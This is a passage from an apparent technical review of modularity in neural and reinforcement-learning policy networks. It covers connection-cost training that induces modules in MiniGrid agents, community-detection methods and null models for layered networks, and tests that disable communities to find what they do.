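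One dataset mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If each kind of picture had its own region of the network, the n-cut should have been lower than for either kind alone, but it fell between the two. Similarly, an agent that does several jobs may not develop a separate group of neurons for each job.

### Whether the groups matter

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested what the groups do. They clustered both weight graphs and co-activation graphs. For the co-activation graphs, they squared the Spearman correlations, which removes the signs, and used pre-ReLU activations, where negative sums still carry information. They then split every group by layer and compared each part with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

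They wanted to know whether each group does a recognisable sub-task, but checking this by hand would take too long. Instead they used two substitutes:

- **Importance** is the loss of accuracy after disabling the group.
- **Coherence** is how consistently the group's neurons respond to some feature. One measure is whether disabling the group harms some classes much more than others. Another is how strongly a single artificial image, optimised for the purpose, can excite the whole group.

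In every network where groups were disabled, more groups than expected ranked near the top for importance, but the average result was weaker. The table shows averages for clustering across the whole network, on a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means no difference from random sets.

| Network | Importance, weight groups | Importance, activation groups | Response to one image, weight groups | Response to one image, activation groups |
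|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.98 | not reported | not reported |

In 13 of 20 combinations of network and method, including a second set of runs that clustered layer by layer, the average group was less important than a random set. A few groups mattered a great deal, but many hardly mattered. This may be because clustering collects neurons with little influence into groups of their own. A researcher studying an agent therefore can't pick one community and assume it is important.

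The class results were worse. In all 20 combinations, disabling a group affected the classes more evenly, on average, than disabling a random set. Horta and colleagues had found communities that grouped the output nodes for animal classes together. Hod and colleagues' results make it less likely that the hidden neurons in such a community specialise in animals, although the two studies used different networks.

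Hod and colleagues take the strong responses to single images as evidence that the groups perform coherent sub-tasks. For activation groups, this reasoning is partly circular, because the algorithm grouped those neurons for having activations that vary together, so an image that excites one will tend to affect the others. The test is fairer for weight groups, where the averages ranged from 0.87 to 1.10 across the networks. Even the highest average corresponds to a response only about 20% stronger than that of random sets.

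### Whether the two kinds of group match

Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between groups of neurons based on weights and groups based on activations in how often they scored unusually well. This surprised them, since the weights contain no direct information about what the network does on real images. But two partitions can score equally well while putting different neurons together.

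Modules in the weights and modules in the activations are likely to differ somewhat. Two identical neurons in the same layer have a co-activation of 1 but no edge between them in the weight graph, although an algorithm may still group them through their shared neighbours. A large weight from a neuron that is almost always inactive makes a heavy edge but usually carries no signal. Lange and colleagues also cite a study in which very sparse connections between two parts of a network did not always give them separate functions.

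*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) shows such a mismatch in a recurrent network trained so that two groups of neurons share as little information as possible. The groups are obvious in the correlations between activations, which have a modularity score of 0.375, but much less clear in the output weights. An index of how far the two groups feed different outputs averaged 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, compared with 0.02 for ordinary training. Someone who looked only at those weights could easily have missed the groups in some runs.

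Weights can also specialise by task without forming clear modules in the activations. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained fully connected networks on five arithmetic tasks at once. They disabled each weight separately and measured how much each task's output changed. After ordinary training, the weights that mattered most for one task formed a large, diffuse set, and keeping only that set did not fully preserve performance on the task. With a strong penalty on the weights, the last hidden layer's weights became highly specialised, but in the deeper layers more of the correlations between neurons moved towards intermediate values rather than simply falling. A co-activation graph might therefore have shown little sign of the specialisation.

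These results suggest that the two graphs measure different things, and that researchers should test whether they agree in each network. Soligo and colleagues combine both graphs in one score.

### What a neuron receives and what it affects

Lange and colleagues explain much of the problem by distinguishing two meanings of "similar". Two neurons are similar upstream if they respond to inputs in the same way, and similar downstream if they affect the network's output in the same way. They measured each kind of similarity in two ways:

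| Measure | Kind | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | their activations rise and fall together across inputs |
| Input sensitivity | upstream | the same small changes to an input move both activations |
| Output sensitivity | downstream | small changes to either activation move the outputs in the same way |
| Loss Hessian | downstream | the effect of one neuron on the training loss depends on the activation of the other |

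They also used a normalised version of each measure. The normalised covariance is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, so co-activation is an upstream measure.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did the downstream measures, but the two kinds agreed little. Before the experiment, the researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly the same clusters. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, while the upstream measures came to agree only through training. Training narrowed the gap between the two kinds only slightly. These results come from digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which are close in size to the grid agent's network but have a very different task.

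The grid agent shows how the two kinds of similarity come apart. Suppose its last hidden layer contains these three neurons, and that one of the original task's obstacles is back on the grid:

| Neuron | Activation | Effect on the action scores |
|---|---|---|
| E | how far the goal is to the right, or 0 if it is not | raises "right" |
| F | the same as E | raises all four scores equally |
| H | 1 if the obstacle is directly to the left, otherwise 0 | raises "right" |

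E and F have a co-activation of 1, so any sensible algorithm will put them in the same community. If the obstacle's position is unrelated to the goal's, E and H have a co-activation of about 0 and will probably be in different communities. Yet E and H both push the agent to the right, while F never changes which action has the highest score.

The normalised output sensitivity gives the opposite grouping. If each neuron raises the scores by one point per unit of activation, the sensitivity is 1 for E and H, and 0.5 for E and F. Even 0.5 is too high, because raising all four scores equally does not change the agent's choice.

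Including the output nodes in the co-activation graph doesn't solve this. F correlates with the score for "right" because E raises that score in the states where F is active. F would look like part of a "move right" community even though it contributes nothing to the decision.

A community in a co-activation graph is best read as a group of neurons that carry similar information about the recorded states. The network may use that information for several purposes, or for none. A single function, such as moving right, may also depend on neurons in several communities.

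Saha and colleagues later measured how much each neuron's activity varied during two unrelated tasks and called a neuron specialised if one task accounted for most of the variation. In the tanh network, 30% of the neurons were specialised by this upstream measure, yet disabling chosen neurons failed to separate the tasks. A search for a better choice of neurons raised the separation score only from 0.00 to 0.08. In the softplus network, 74% of the neurons were specialised, and disabling chosen neurons did separate the tasks.

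For a small agent, a researcher could easily add a downstream graph. The gradient of each action score with respect to each neuron's activation shows how a small change to that neuron would shift the score. Averaging these gradients over the recorded states would hide effects that change sign between states, so comparing the neurons within each state and then averaging the similarities would be better. Groups that appear in both graphs would be the most promising candidates for modules.

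### Why modules would form at all

Brains have a clear reason to be modular. Long connections take up space, use energy and delay signals, so brains benefit from keeping neurons that work together close to each other. A fully connected layer has no such constraints. Each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, no connection is longer than another, and swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. By this argument, we have no reason to expect an ordinary policy network to form modules.

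Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, have proposed several other causes of emergent modularity. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo, accepts that connection costs promote modules but argues that they can't be the only cause, because designs on computers are sometimes modular even though distance doesn't affect them. Bushnaq also points out that limiting the number of connections could have a similar effect to a penalty on their length. The network would have to keep the connections it needs most, and these would reflect which features of the world are more closely linked.

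Filan and colleagues' pruning experiments test something close to this and give it modest support. Pruning lowered the average n-cut of their digit classifiers from 10.02 to 8.88, but it also lowered the average for the shuffled copies from 10.17 to 9.18. Most of the drop therefore comes from having fewer connections, regardless of how they are arranged. In the small convolutional networks, pruning never produced a network with a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies.

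A penalty on the number or size of connections also does nothing to place related neurons near each other. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes recurrent networks in which an L1 penalty produced groups of neurons with similar functions, scattered at random across the layer. The scattering doesn't harm the network, but it makes the groups harder to find, which is one motivation for penalties based on distance.

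Another explanation is that modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post based on a chapter by the biologist Uri Alon, supports this conclusion with experiments in which Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits on a computer. With a fixed goal, the circuits became tangled. When the goal changed every 20 generations but kept reusing the same sub-goals, the circuits became modular.

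This theory is appealing for reinforcement learning because many agents face changing goals. The taxi's destination varies, for example, while the rules of driving stay the same. But the circuits evolved through random changes and selection, whereas agents usually learn by gradient descent. A later attempt to replicate a version of the experiment with small neural networks produced no modules, even with changing goals.

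Bushnaq has also suggested that size alone could make networks modular. As a network grows, its parts can interact in more ways, and tuning all those interactions together becomes harder. In a large enough network, the only good solutions training can find may be those in which many interactions are zero. This would explain why tiny networks tend to be tangled and very large ones show some structure.

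Filan and colleagues' results don't fit Bushnaq's suggestion neatly, since their fully connected networks were reliably clusterable without a penalty and their larger VGG networks were not. But the two types differ in much more than size, so comparing them is not a fair test. A better test would be to train the same agent with layers of 32, 128 and 512 neurons and compare each network with its shuffled copies. If Bushnaq's suggestion is right, the grid agent's 1,216 weights are probably too few for modules to form without a penalty.

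## Training a policy network to form separate modules

If a network as small as the grid agent's is unlikely to form modules by itself, a researcher can change the training to favor them. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, using a constraint based on brains. They gave every neuron a position and penalized each connection, with the penalty increasing with the connection's weight and length.

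### The connection cost

Each neuron has a position x between 0 and 1 within its layer, and each layer has a position y, with neighbouring layers 1 apart. The length of the connection between neurons i and j is

d = √[(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²]

Two neurons directly opposite each other are 1 apart. A connection from one end of a layer to the far end of the next has length √2, or about 1.41. (The printed formula has a plus sign between the layer positions, but lengths from 1 to √2, the range that Soligo and colleagues give, require a minus sign.)

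Training then minimises the usual PPO loss plus the connection cost

λ Σ ln[1 + |w|(d − c)]

The sum covers all the connections, w is a connection's weight, c is an offset slightly below 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 0.95 and λ = 1, single connections cost this much:

| Weight | Cost at length 1 | Cost at length 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.21 |
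| 2 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.20 |

The offset makes the penalty depend much more strongly on connection length. For a weight of 0.5, the penalty at the longest length is more than eight times the penalty at the shortest, whereas without the offset it would be only about a third larger (0.53 versus 0.41).

The logarithm in the cost shrinks small weights to almost nothing but leaves a few large ones, because its push toward zero weakens as a weight grows. For the longest connections, the slope of the cost is 0.46 near zero but only 0.14 at a weight of 5. An L2 penalty pushes hardest on large weights and barely affects small ones, so it tends to leave many small weights. An L1 penalty pushes equally on every weight, including the large ones that the policy needs.

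The penalty is also lower when a function is concentrated in one connection. Two of the longest connections with weights of 0.5 have a combined penalty of 0.42, while a single one with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 0.38. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases.

### Swapping neurons

Neurons start in arbitrary positions, so a useful connection may be long by accident. Suppose input X is at position 0 and input Y is at position 1. In the next layer, the neuron at position 0 has a weight of 2 from Y, and the neuron at position 1 has a weight of 2 from X. Both connections have the maximum length, and their combined penalty is 1.31. If the two neurons swap positions and keep all their weights, both connections have length 1 and the penalty falls to 0.19. The network still computes the same function.

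Gradient descent can't easily find this improvement because it would have to build new connections while removing the old ones, which might make the policy worse along the way. Soligo and colleagues therefore swap neurons within a layer during training when this lowers the total connection cost.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced the technique, called brain-inspired modular training. A layer of 32 neurons has about 10³⁵ possible orders, too many to try. Instead, every 200 training steps, the method ranks the neurons by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. For each neuron near the top of the ranking, it makes the single swap that lowers the connection penalty most, if any swap lowers it.

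The inputs and outputs need positions too. If "left" and "right" are at opposite ends of the output layer, a module for horizontal movement needs long connections, which training penalizes. Liu and colleagues usually let inputs and outputs swap positions as well, so the result depends less on their original order. In their digit classifier, the outputs for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other.

### When to apply the penalty

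The logarithmic cost pushes hardest on weights near zero, so a connection is hard to restore once it has disappeared. A strong penalty at the start could remove connections before the agent has learned which ones it needs. In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues began with a weak penalty, made it ten times stronger for the middle half of training, and then weakened it again.

Timing may matter less for other penalties. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers and language models with a different penalty, and their results did not depend on when they switched it on.

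Soligo and colleagues describe their training schedule inconsistently. The main text gives 4 million frames followed by 2 million, but an appendix gives a split of 80% and 20%, which would be 4.8 million and 1.2 million frames for the same total.

After training with the penalty, they prune the network by setting the weakest weights to zero. They then fine-tune it, training it further so the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones.

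### Three grid tasks

Soligo and colleagues tested the method in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for reinforcement learning:

- *Dynamic obstacles* is the full version of the earlier grid example, with three moving balls as the obstacles.
- In *go to key*, it has to reach the correct key.
- *3D dynamic obstacles* adds a third direction of movement to the first task.

The agent receives symbolic observations, a short list of numbers such as coordinates, instead of a picture. This makes the problem much easier to divide, because a network given pixels would first have to locate everything, and both horizontal and vertical movement would depend on that step.

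As the penalty increased, the networks with two layers of 32 neurons separated into one module per axis of movement. Networks trained on flat grids formed a left-right module and an up-down module, and those trained on the 3D grid formed three modules. A modified Louvain algorithm detected the modules, and disabling one mostly stopped movement along its axis.

Soligo and colleagues also found a second structure in the key task, so the penalty does not always produce the same arrangement. The networks collapsed when the penalty was too high, because the penalty is lowest for a network with no connections.

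### What the modules cost

When modules appeared, the agents' average return fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in two of the tasks and by 0.8% in the third. Training took 17% longer, but the final networks had roughly 90% fewer parameters. For the simplified grid agent, a cut of that size would leave about 120 of its 1,216 weights, few enough for a person to inspect one by one.

A loss of 12% is substantial for such simple tasks. The average return also doesn't show whether the agent takes slightly longer routes or collides more often, which matters more for safety than the percentage.

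Some of the loss may come from the separation itself. An agent needs both of a ball's coordinates to know whether the ball is directly to its left. A left-right module that received only horizontal coordinates could not distinguish a ball in the next cell from a harmless one that is one column to the left but three rows up. Complete separation by axis is fine for reaching a fixed goal on an empty grid, but avoiding obstacles requires combining some information from both axes. If this explanation is right, the penalty makes the agent easier to understand partly by preventing it from learning useful connections between the axes.

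Pruning also makes the modules harder to interpret. A network with about 120 weights could split into separate parts simply because few connections remain, as with the pruned classifiers that Filan and colleagues tested. The match between the parts and the axes of movement is much better evidence than the separation alone. The right comparison is an equally sparse agent whose training ignored distance.

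### Separating the effects of distance and swaps

Liu and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a small regression problem. The network received four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and had to output x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. They removed one ingredient at a time:

| Training | Resulting network |
|---|---|
| L1 penalty only | fairly sparse, but not modular |
| L1 penalty with distance | reasonably easy to interpret |
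| L1 penalty with swaps | reasonably easy to interpret |
| L1 penalty with distance and swaps | two clear parallel modules |

The full method had slightly higher test error than ordinary training, but lower than the L1 penalty alone. When Liu and colleagues pruned the networks, the full method and the version with distance but no swaps did best. So distance accounted for most of the pruning benefit, while swaps mainly made the structure easier to see. But they judged modularity by eye on a single toy problem, so this is weak evidence about agents.

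*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) compares penalties with and without a distance term in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. With the distance term, modularity kept rising as the penalty grew stronger, while without it, modularity rose less and peaked before the penalty reached its maximum. This also suggests that sparsity produces some modularity and that distance adds to it.

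### Where the method came from

Soligo and colleagues changed the form of the penalty but kept the basic design of brain-inspired modular training, which penalizes each connection by its length times its absolute weight. Earlier researchers had also penalized connections, but they evolved tiny networks instead of using gradient descent.

One of Liu and colleagues' tests closely resembles the grid. The network had to compute two outputs that share no inputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two modules, one for each output, much as the grid agents split by axis.

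Another test shows why it is risky to infer modules' functions from a diagram. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules. Liu and colleagues concluded that all three were voting on the same answer, rather than each handling a different part of the problem. Disabling any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights also noticeably changed the connections in the later layers, although the general tree-like shape remained. A researcher who trains only one modular agent should therefore be cautious about concluding which neurons do what, even if the number of modules is stable.

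Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest at most. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on modular addition. The error rose about eightfold on one of the three symbolic formulas and about elevenfold on another, but it was still tiny. All the networks were small.

The other main source, *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (Achterberg et al., 2023), studied recurrent networks whose neurons had fixed positions in three-dimensional space. Training with a penalty on long connections produced modular networks in which neurons with similar functions were close together. Individual neurons still responded to mixtures of variables, so a network can be modular even if its neurons are hard to interpret.

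A later study of such networks, *Paying the Price for Reach* (2025), found that penalties from 0.05 to 0.10 produced a modular structure without harming performance. The best penalty depended on network size, and networks with 100 or more neurons reacted differently to strong penalties than networks with 50. Someone training a larger agent would probably have to search for a suitable penalty again.

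### Other ways to train for modules

A distance penalty leaves it to training to decide which neurons belong together. Other methods fix the groups first and then discourage connections between them. Golechha and colleagues divide each layer into equal blocks and reward a high value of

C = (sum of squared weights inside blocks) / (sum of all squared weights)

With two groups, a random division gives C = 0.5. An ordinary image classifier reached only 0.6, even after an algorithm searched for good groups. Training networks to increase C worked much better. A small transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly with completely separate blocks.

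However, separating the weights did not make the blocks more specialised. In an image classifier, one block was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks in the ordinary classifier had also specialised in classes. In language models, neither kind of training produced blocks that specialised in a subject. The main benefit was smaller circuits, which gave researchers fewer connections to search when tracing a computation. Filan and colleagues had also trained fully connected classifiers to be more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy.

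*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) makes blocks of neurons compete for inputs rather than acting on the weights directly. For each image, only the block with the strongest activation stays active. Two extra terms in the loss encourage a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the blocks overall.

On 100 classes of photographs, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. The winning block also carried about 18 times as much information about the image's class as the most active block in an ordinary network. Rossigneux and Haroun then disabled each block and measured the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on the classes that mostly used it and on all the others:

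| Training | Layer | Its own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Competition | third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Penalty on weights between blocks | second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Penalty on weights between blocks | third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Ordinary | second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

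By this test, competition was hardly better than ordinary training in the second layer, despite the large gain in information, but it was clearly better in the third. The weight penalty did well in both layers, but one or two blocks became responsible for most of the classes. Which method looks best therefore depends on the measure.

Distance and competition may not be necessary for modules to form. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks learn modular solutions to modular tasks if the noise in each neuron grows with its activation. Constant noise does not have this effect. The study also derives a penalty that imitates the effect without noise. It encourages neurons to respond only to certain inputs, which lowers overall activation. The approach could suit policy networks because it requires no artificial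 layout of neurons, but the experiments did not involve agents.

*Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam, 2026) describes the newest experiment with agents. It used spiking networks with one group of neurons for the observation, one for each action, and two "latent" groups for internal state. The learning rule strengthens connections that keep activity inside a group and weakens those that let it leave. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the rule raised the average return during training by 65 to 87 points over the same network without it.

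In two of the three spiking models trained with the rule, cutting all of the latent groups' outgoing connections had almost no effect on the return. Removing the groups entirely did lower the return, because the signals they had been absorbing then went to the action groups and upset the balance there. Ramavarapu and colleagues conclude that the latent groups served mostly as a drain for these signals. This suggests that a training method can produce well-separated groups that compute nothing the agent uses.

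### When separate parts specialise

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied when separate groups of neurons specialise in different functions. They built recurrent networks from two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own handwritten digit as input. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and would ideally need only one bit of information about the other digit, namely whether it was odd or even.

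They varied p, the share of possible connections between groups that were present. The modularity score here is Q = (1 − p)/[2(1 + p)], with a maximum of 0.5. Even when Q was above 0.4, meaning that fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between groups were present, the groups specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when the groups were almost completely separate. It was also stronger when the groups were small and received different inputs, and it disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated.

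By these standards, the MiniGrid agents are close to an ideal case. Their networks are tiny, pruning removes most of the connections, and horizontal and vertical positions can vary separately. Dorrell et al. (2025) argue in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that the range of combinations matters more than strict statistical independence. If the goal can be far right and far up, far right and far down, and so on, a network benefits from representing the two distances separately. If an agent always travels along a diagonal, it lacks this variety, and a penalty might not produce one module per axis. In Pong, where the player moves along only one axis, the same training produced only one module.

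### Explaining an agent or building one

One objection is that we can learn little about agents trained without a penalty by studying modules that a penalty created. An ordinary agent could solve the same grid with every neuron involved in both axes, and studying the modular agent would not rule this out.

Soligo and colleagues present their method as a way to build interpretable policies, not to explain existing ones. This answers the objection well, but it makes the fall in return more important. A developer has to use the modular agent itself, because it and the better-performing ordinary agent may have different flaws. An operator who cares about safety might accept a 12% lower return for a policy that people can check, but only if the modules make checking easier.

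It would help if developers could add modules to an agent they had already trained. Golechha and colleagues tried something similar by fine-tuning existing language models with their penalty. The models became more modular, but the blocks didn't specialise, and one of the models, Gemma, did worse on chemistry problems with the penalty than without it. Nobody has shown that a large policy network would respond better.

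Researchers can also use modular agents to test the tools they apply to ordinary ones. In a MiniGrid agent with one visible module per axis, it is fairly clear which groups a community detection algorithm should find. If the algorithm can't recover those modules, there is little reason to trust the communities it finds in a network like the taxi agent's, where the correct grouping is unknown.

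## Detecting modules in a layered network

The plain Louvain algorithm gets the modules wrong even in a MiniGrid agent with one visible module per axis, which should be an easy case for community detection. When Soligo and colleagues ran it on the weight graphs of their first modular agents, it split the two modules visible in the diagrams into smaller pieces.

The modularity scores are evidence of the same problem. They averaged 0.12 without a connection penalty and about 0.53 at the penalty where two modules began to appear consistently. Two communities can score at most 0.5, so at least some of the partitions at that penalty had three or more. Soligo and colleagues suspected that the null model was the cause, because it does not account for the lack of connections between neurons in the same layer.

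### Two pathways that share an input

A small network shows what goes wrong. It has three inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs:

| From | To | Weight of each connection |
|---|---|---|
| X, the horizontal distance to the goal | h1, h2 | 1 |
| Y, the vertical distance to the goal | v1, v2 | 1 |
| S, which is 1 if a ball is next to the agent and otherwise 0 | h1, h2, v1, v2 | 3 |
| h1, h2 | h3 | 1 |
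| v1, v2 | v3 | 1 |
| h3 | "right" | 3 |
| v3 | "up" | 3 |

A person would see a horizontal pathway and a vertical one, with S feeding both. If we put S in the horizontal pathway, this partition has a modularity score of 0.24. Louvain instead divides the network mostly by layer, with a score of 0.32. One community contains all three inputs and the whole first hidden layer, and the other two pair h3 with "right" and v3 with "up".

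The shared input, S, is part of the cause. Its connections carry 12 of the network's 26 units of weight, and putting S in either pathway cuts 6 of those units. Grouping S with all four of its neighbours cuts none of them. An input that feeds many neurons can therefore pull most of a layer into one dense group, even if those neurons have different functions.

The null model makes this worse because it assigns an expected weight to every pair of nodes, in proportion to the product of their degrees. The expected weight between h1 and h2 is 5 × 5/52 ≈ 0.48, although they are in the same layer and can't be connected. If we leave S out of the horizontal pathway and count each node's pairing with itself, 58% of the expected weight inside the pathway is between nodes that can't be connected. Each such pair lowers the score of a community that runs through several layers.

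*Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (Barber, 2007) describes this penalty for graphs with two kinds of nodes, such as people and the events they attend. Each edge joins a person to an event, so putting two people in the same community lowers the score unless their shared events offset the loss.

### Null models for layered graphs

Barber's solution is to set the expected number of edges between two nodes of the same kind to zero. Narimanzadeh, Hiraoka and Kivelä (2025) propose a more general null model in *Block-corrected Modularity for Community Detection*. It preserves the number of edges between every pair of known groups, or blocks. They designed it for citation networks, where papers from the same period can look like a community just because publication dates limit which papers can cite each other.

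In a policy network, each layer could be a block. The expected weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer would then be

(i's outgoing weight × j's incoming weight) / (total weight between the two layers)

and for any other pair it would be zero. This reverses the result for the small network. The two pathways now score 0.27, and Louvain's partition scores 0.12. S no longer distorts anything, because its weight to each pathway is exactly what the null model expects. Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested their method on artificial graphs and citation networks, so it may not do as well on a trained agent, but it would be a cheap thing to try.

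*Community detection in directed acyclic graphs* (Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda, 2015) derives a null model for graphs whose edges always point from a higher layer to a lower one. On citation networks and similar graphs, ignoring the order of the layers gave nearly as good a partition, even by the paper's own corrected score. This is only weak evidence that the choice of null model hardly matters for policy networks. A paper can cite work from almost any earlier date, so the ordinary null model places relatively few edges where none can exist. In the simplified grid agent, by contrast, only 1,216 of the 2,415 pairs of nodes can have a connection.

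Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, also concluded that ordinary community detection is unsuitable for layered networks. Within each layer, their method groups neurons that have similar connections to the layers before and after, instead of looking for groups with dense internal connections. In the small network, h1 and h2 would belong together because both receive input from X and S and both feed h3. The method then links groups in different layers if there are enough connections between them.

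### The extended Louvain algorithm

Soligo and colleagues kept Louvain but changed its input and added a second stage:

1. Run the agent and compute the correlation between every pair of neurons.
2. Remove the input layer, then run Louvain separately on the weight graph and on the correlation graph.
3. Attach each input to the community with which it has the strongest connections.
4. Score the weight partition by its isolation and its correlation alignment.
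5. Merge two adjacent communities if this raises the score, and repeat until no merge helps.

The method is called the internal variant because step 2 removes the inputs. This prevents a shared input from causing neurons to be grouped together. Step 5 repairs modules that Louvain has split.

Isolation is the share of a community's total connection weight that stays inside it. Suppose the horizontal pathway includes S. The weight inside is 2 from X, 6 from S, 2 into h3 and 3 into "right", for a total of 13. Another 6 runs from S to the vertical pathway, so the isolation is 13/19 ≈ 0.68. The vertical pathway has 7 inside and the same 6 connecting it to S, so its isolation is 7/13 ≈ 0.54.

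Correlation alignment is the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the weight partition and the correlation partition. It is high if strongly connected neurons also tend to be active together. The correlation graph is a useful check on the weight partition because it can have edges within a layer, so the layers don't restrict its communities.

In the small network, S is usually 0, so its large weights rarely carry a signal. The activations of h1, h2 and h3 mostly follow X, and those of v1, v2 and v3 mostly follow Y. Suppose the correlation graph therefore separates the two pathways. Three possible partitions then have these scores, with isolation averaged over the communities and alignment calculated without the inputs:

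| Partition | Modularity score | Isolation | Correlation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain's three communities | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Two pathways, with S in the horizontal one | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Everything in one community | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Isolation alone is a poor guide because it is highest when everything is in one community, and it is higher for Louvain's partition than for the two pathways. Correlation alignment does identify the pathways here.

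The order of the steps also matters. Merging can't separate neurons that are already in the same community, so it can't undo Louvain's mixture of h1, h2, v1 and v2. If the score were only isolation plus alignment, merging Louvain's three communities would raise it from 0.75 to 0.92 and then to 1.00, and everything would end up in one community. The internal variant leaves out the inputs at first, so no connections remain between the two pathways and Louvain finds both pathways immediately. X then joins the horizontal pathway and Y the vertical one. S could join either, since its total weight to each is 6.

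### Results on the MiniGrid agents

Soligo and colleagues first tried to avoid Louvain's splits with a method related to the spectral clustering that Filan and colleagues had used. They computed the second eigenvector of the weight graph's adjacency matrix, which assigns a number to every neuron, and divided the neurons at the largest gap between those numbers. The two groups clearly matched the modules in the diagrams. But a single cut always gives two groups, however many modules the network has. Louvain determines the number of communities itself, which is useful for larger agents where that number isn't known in advance. The extended algorithm does this too, and Soligo and colleagues applied it to all three MiniGrid tasks, including the 3D grid, where one cut could not have separated the three modules.

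Leaving out the input layer suits these agents. In the first modular networks that Soligo and colleagues trained, the two modules became independent in the second and third layers of weights but still shared inputs in the first. The modules of an agent like the taxi may share inputs even more, because every movement decision depends on whether the passenger is on board.

The key-finding task is a harder case. Its agents sometimes developed a structure other than one module per axis, so the algorithm doesn't always have an obvious correct answer to find. The agent also has to work out which key is the right one, and both horizontal and vertical movement depend on this, so some sharing between modules is probably unavoidable.

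### What the scores are worth

Soligo and colleagues state on their project page that they optimise modules for isolation and correlation alignment. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has found the right groups. The merging step, for example, accepts a merge only if it raises the score.

Merging two connected communities also always raises isolation above their pooled value, whether or not they have the same function, because the weight between them becomes internal. A useful baseline would be to merge the same number of adjacent communities at random and measure how much isolation rises.

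A gain in alignment would be harder to dismiss, because merging everything into one module would reduce alignment to zero. But alignment measures agreement with another Louvain partition, which may have its own faults. Soligo and colleagues keep negative correlations, for which the standard null model can give impossible expected values. Two partitions can also agree because both are too coarse.

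Testing the algorithm on networks with known modules would be more convincing. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018) did this with a different detection method. It generated data from three independent networks, trained a single network on all of it and searched that network for communities. Each community matched one of the three original networks. A researcher could easily run the same test on an agent by training two small policies on separate tasks, placing them side by side in one network, adding a few weak connections between them and counting how many neurons the algorithm assigns to the correct policy.

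The algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one community. In the small network, S is tied between two modules, so a tiny change in one weight would move it from one to the other. A reader of the diagram might conclude that only horizontal movement depends on nearby balls, which would be a dangerous mistake in a task where collisions end the episode. *Extending the definition of modularity to directed graphs with overlapping communities* (2008) describes a modularity score that allows a node to belong to several communities. A simpler precaution is to list every input that is connected almost as strongly to a second community as to its first.

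Correlation alignment may also mean little for an agent trained with little or no connection penalty, because neither graph may have clear communities. Louvain will still partition both graphs, so a researcher should average the alignment over many runs. The problem is serious for anyone analysing existing agents, since almost all of them, including the taxi agent and the cleaning robot, were trained without such a penalty.

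## Testing what a community does by disabling it

Community detection shows which neurons belong together but not what each community does. To find out, Soligo and colleagues damaged one community at a time in three of their trained agents. They let each damaged agent play 10,000 episodes and recorded which way it moved and how its moves turned out.

They used two kinds of damage. To disable a community, they set all its parameters to −50. To make it misbehave, they reversed the sign of every parameter. Disabling had these effects:

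| Agent | Disabled community | Share of moves along that axis | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles | forward-backward | 36% → 6% | 0.77 → 0.40 |
| | left-right | 43% → 6% | 0.77 → 0.45 |
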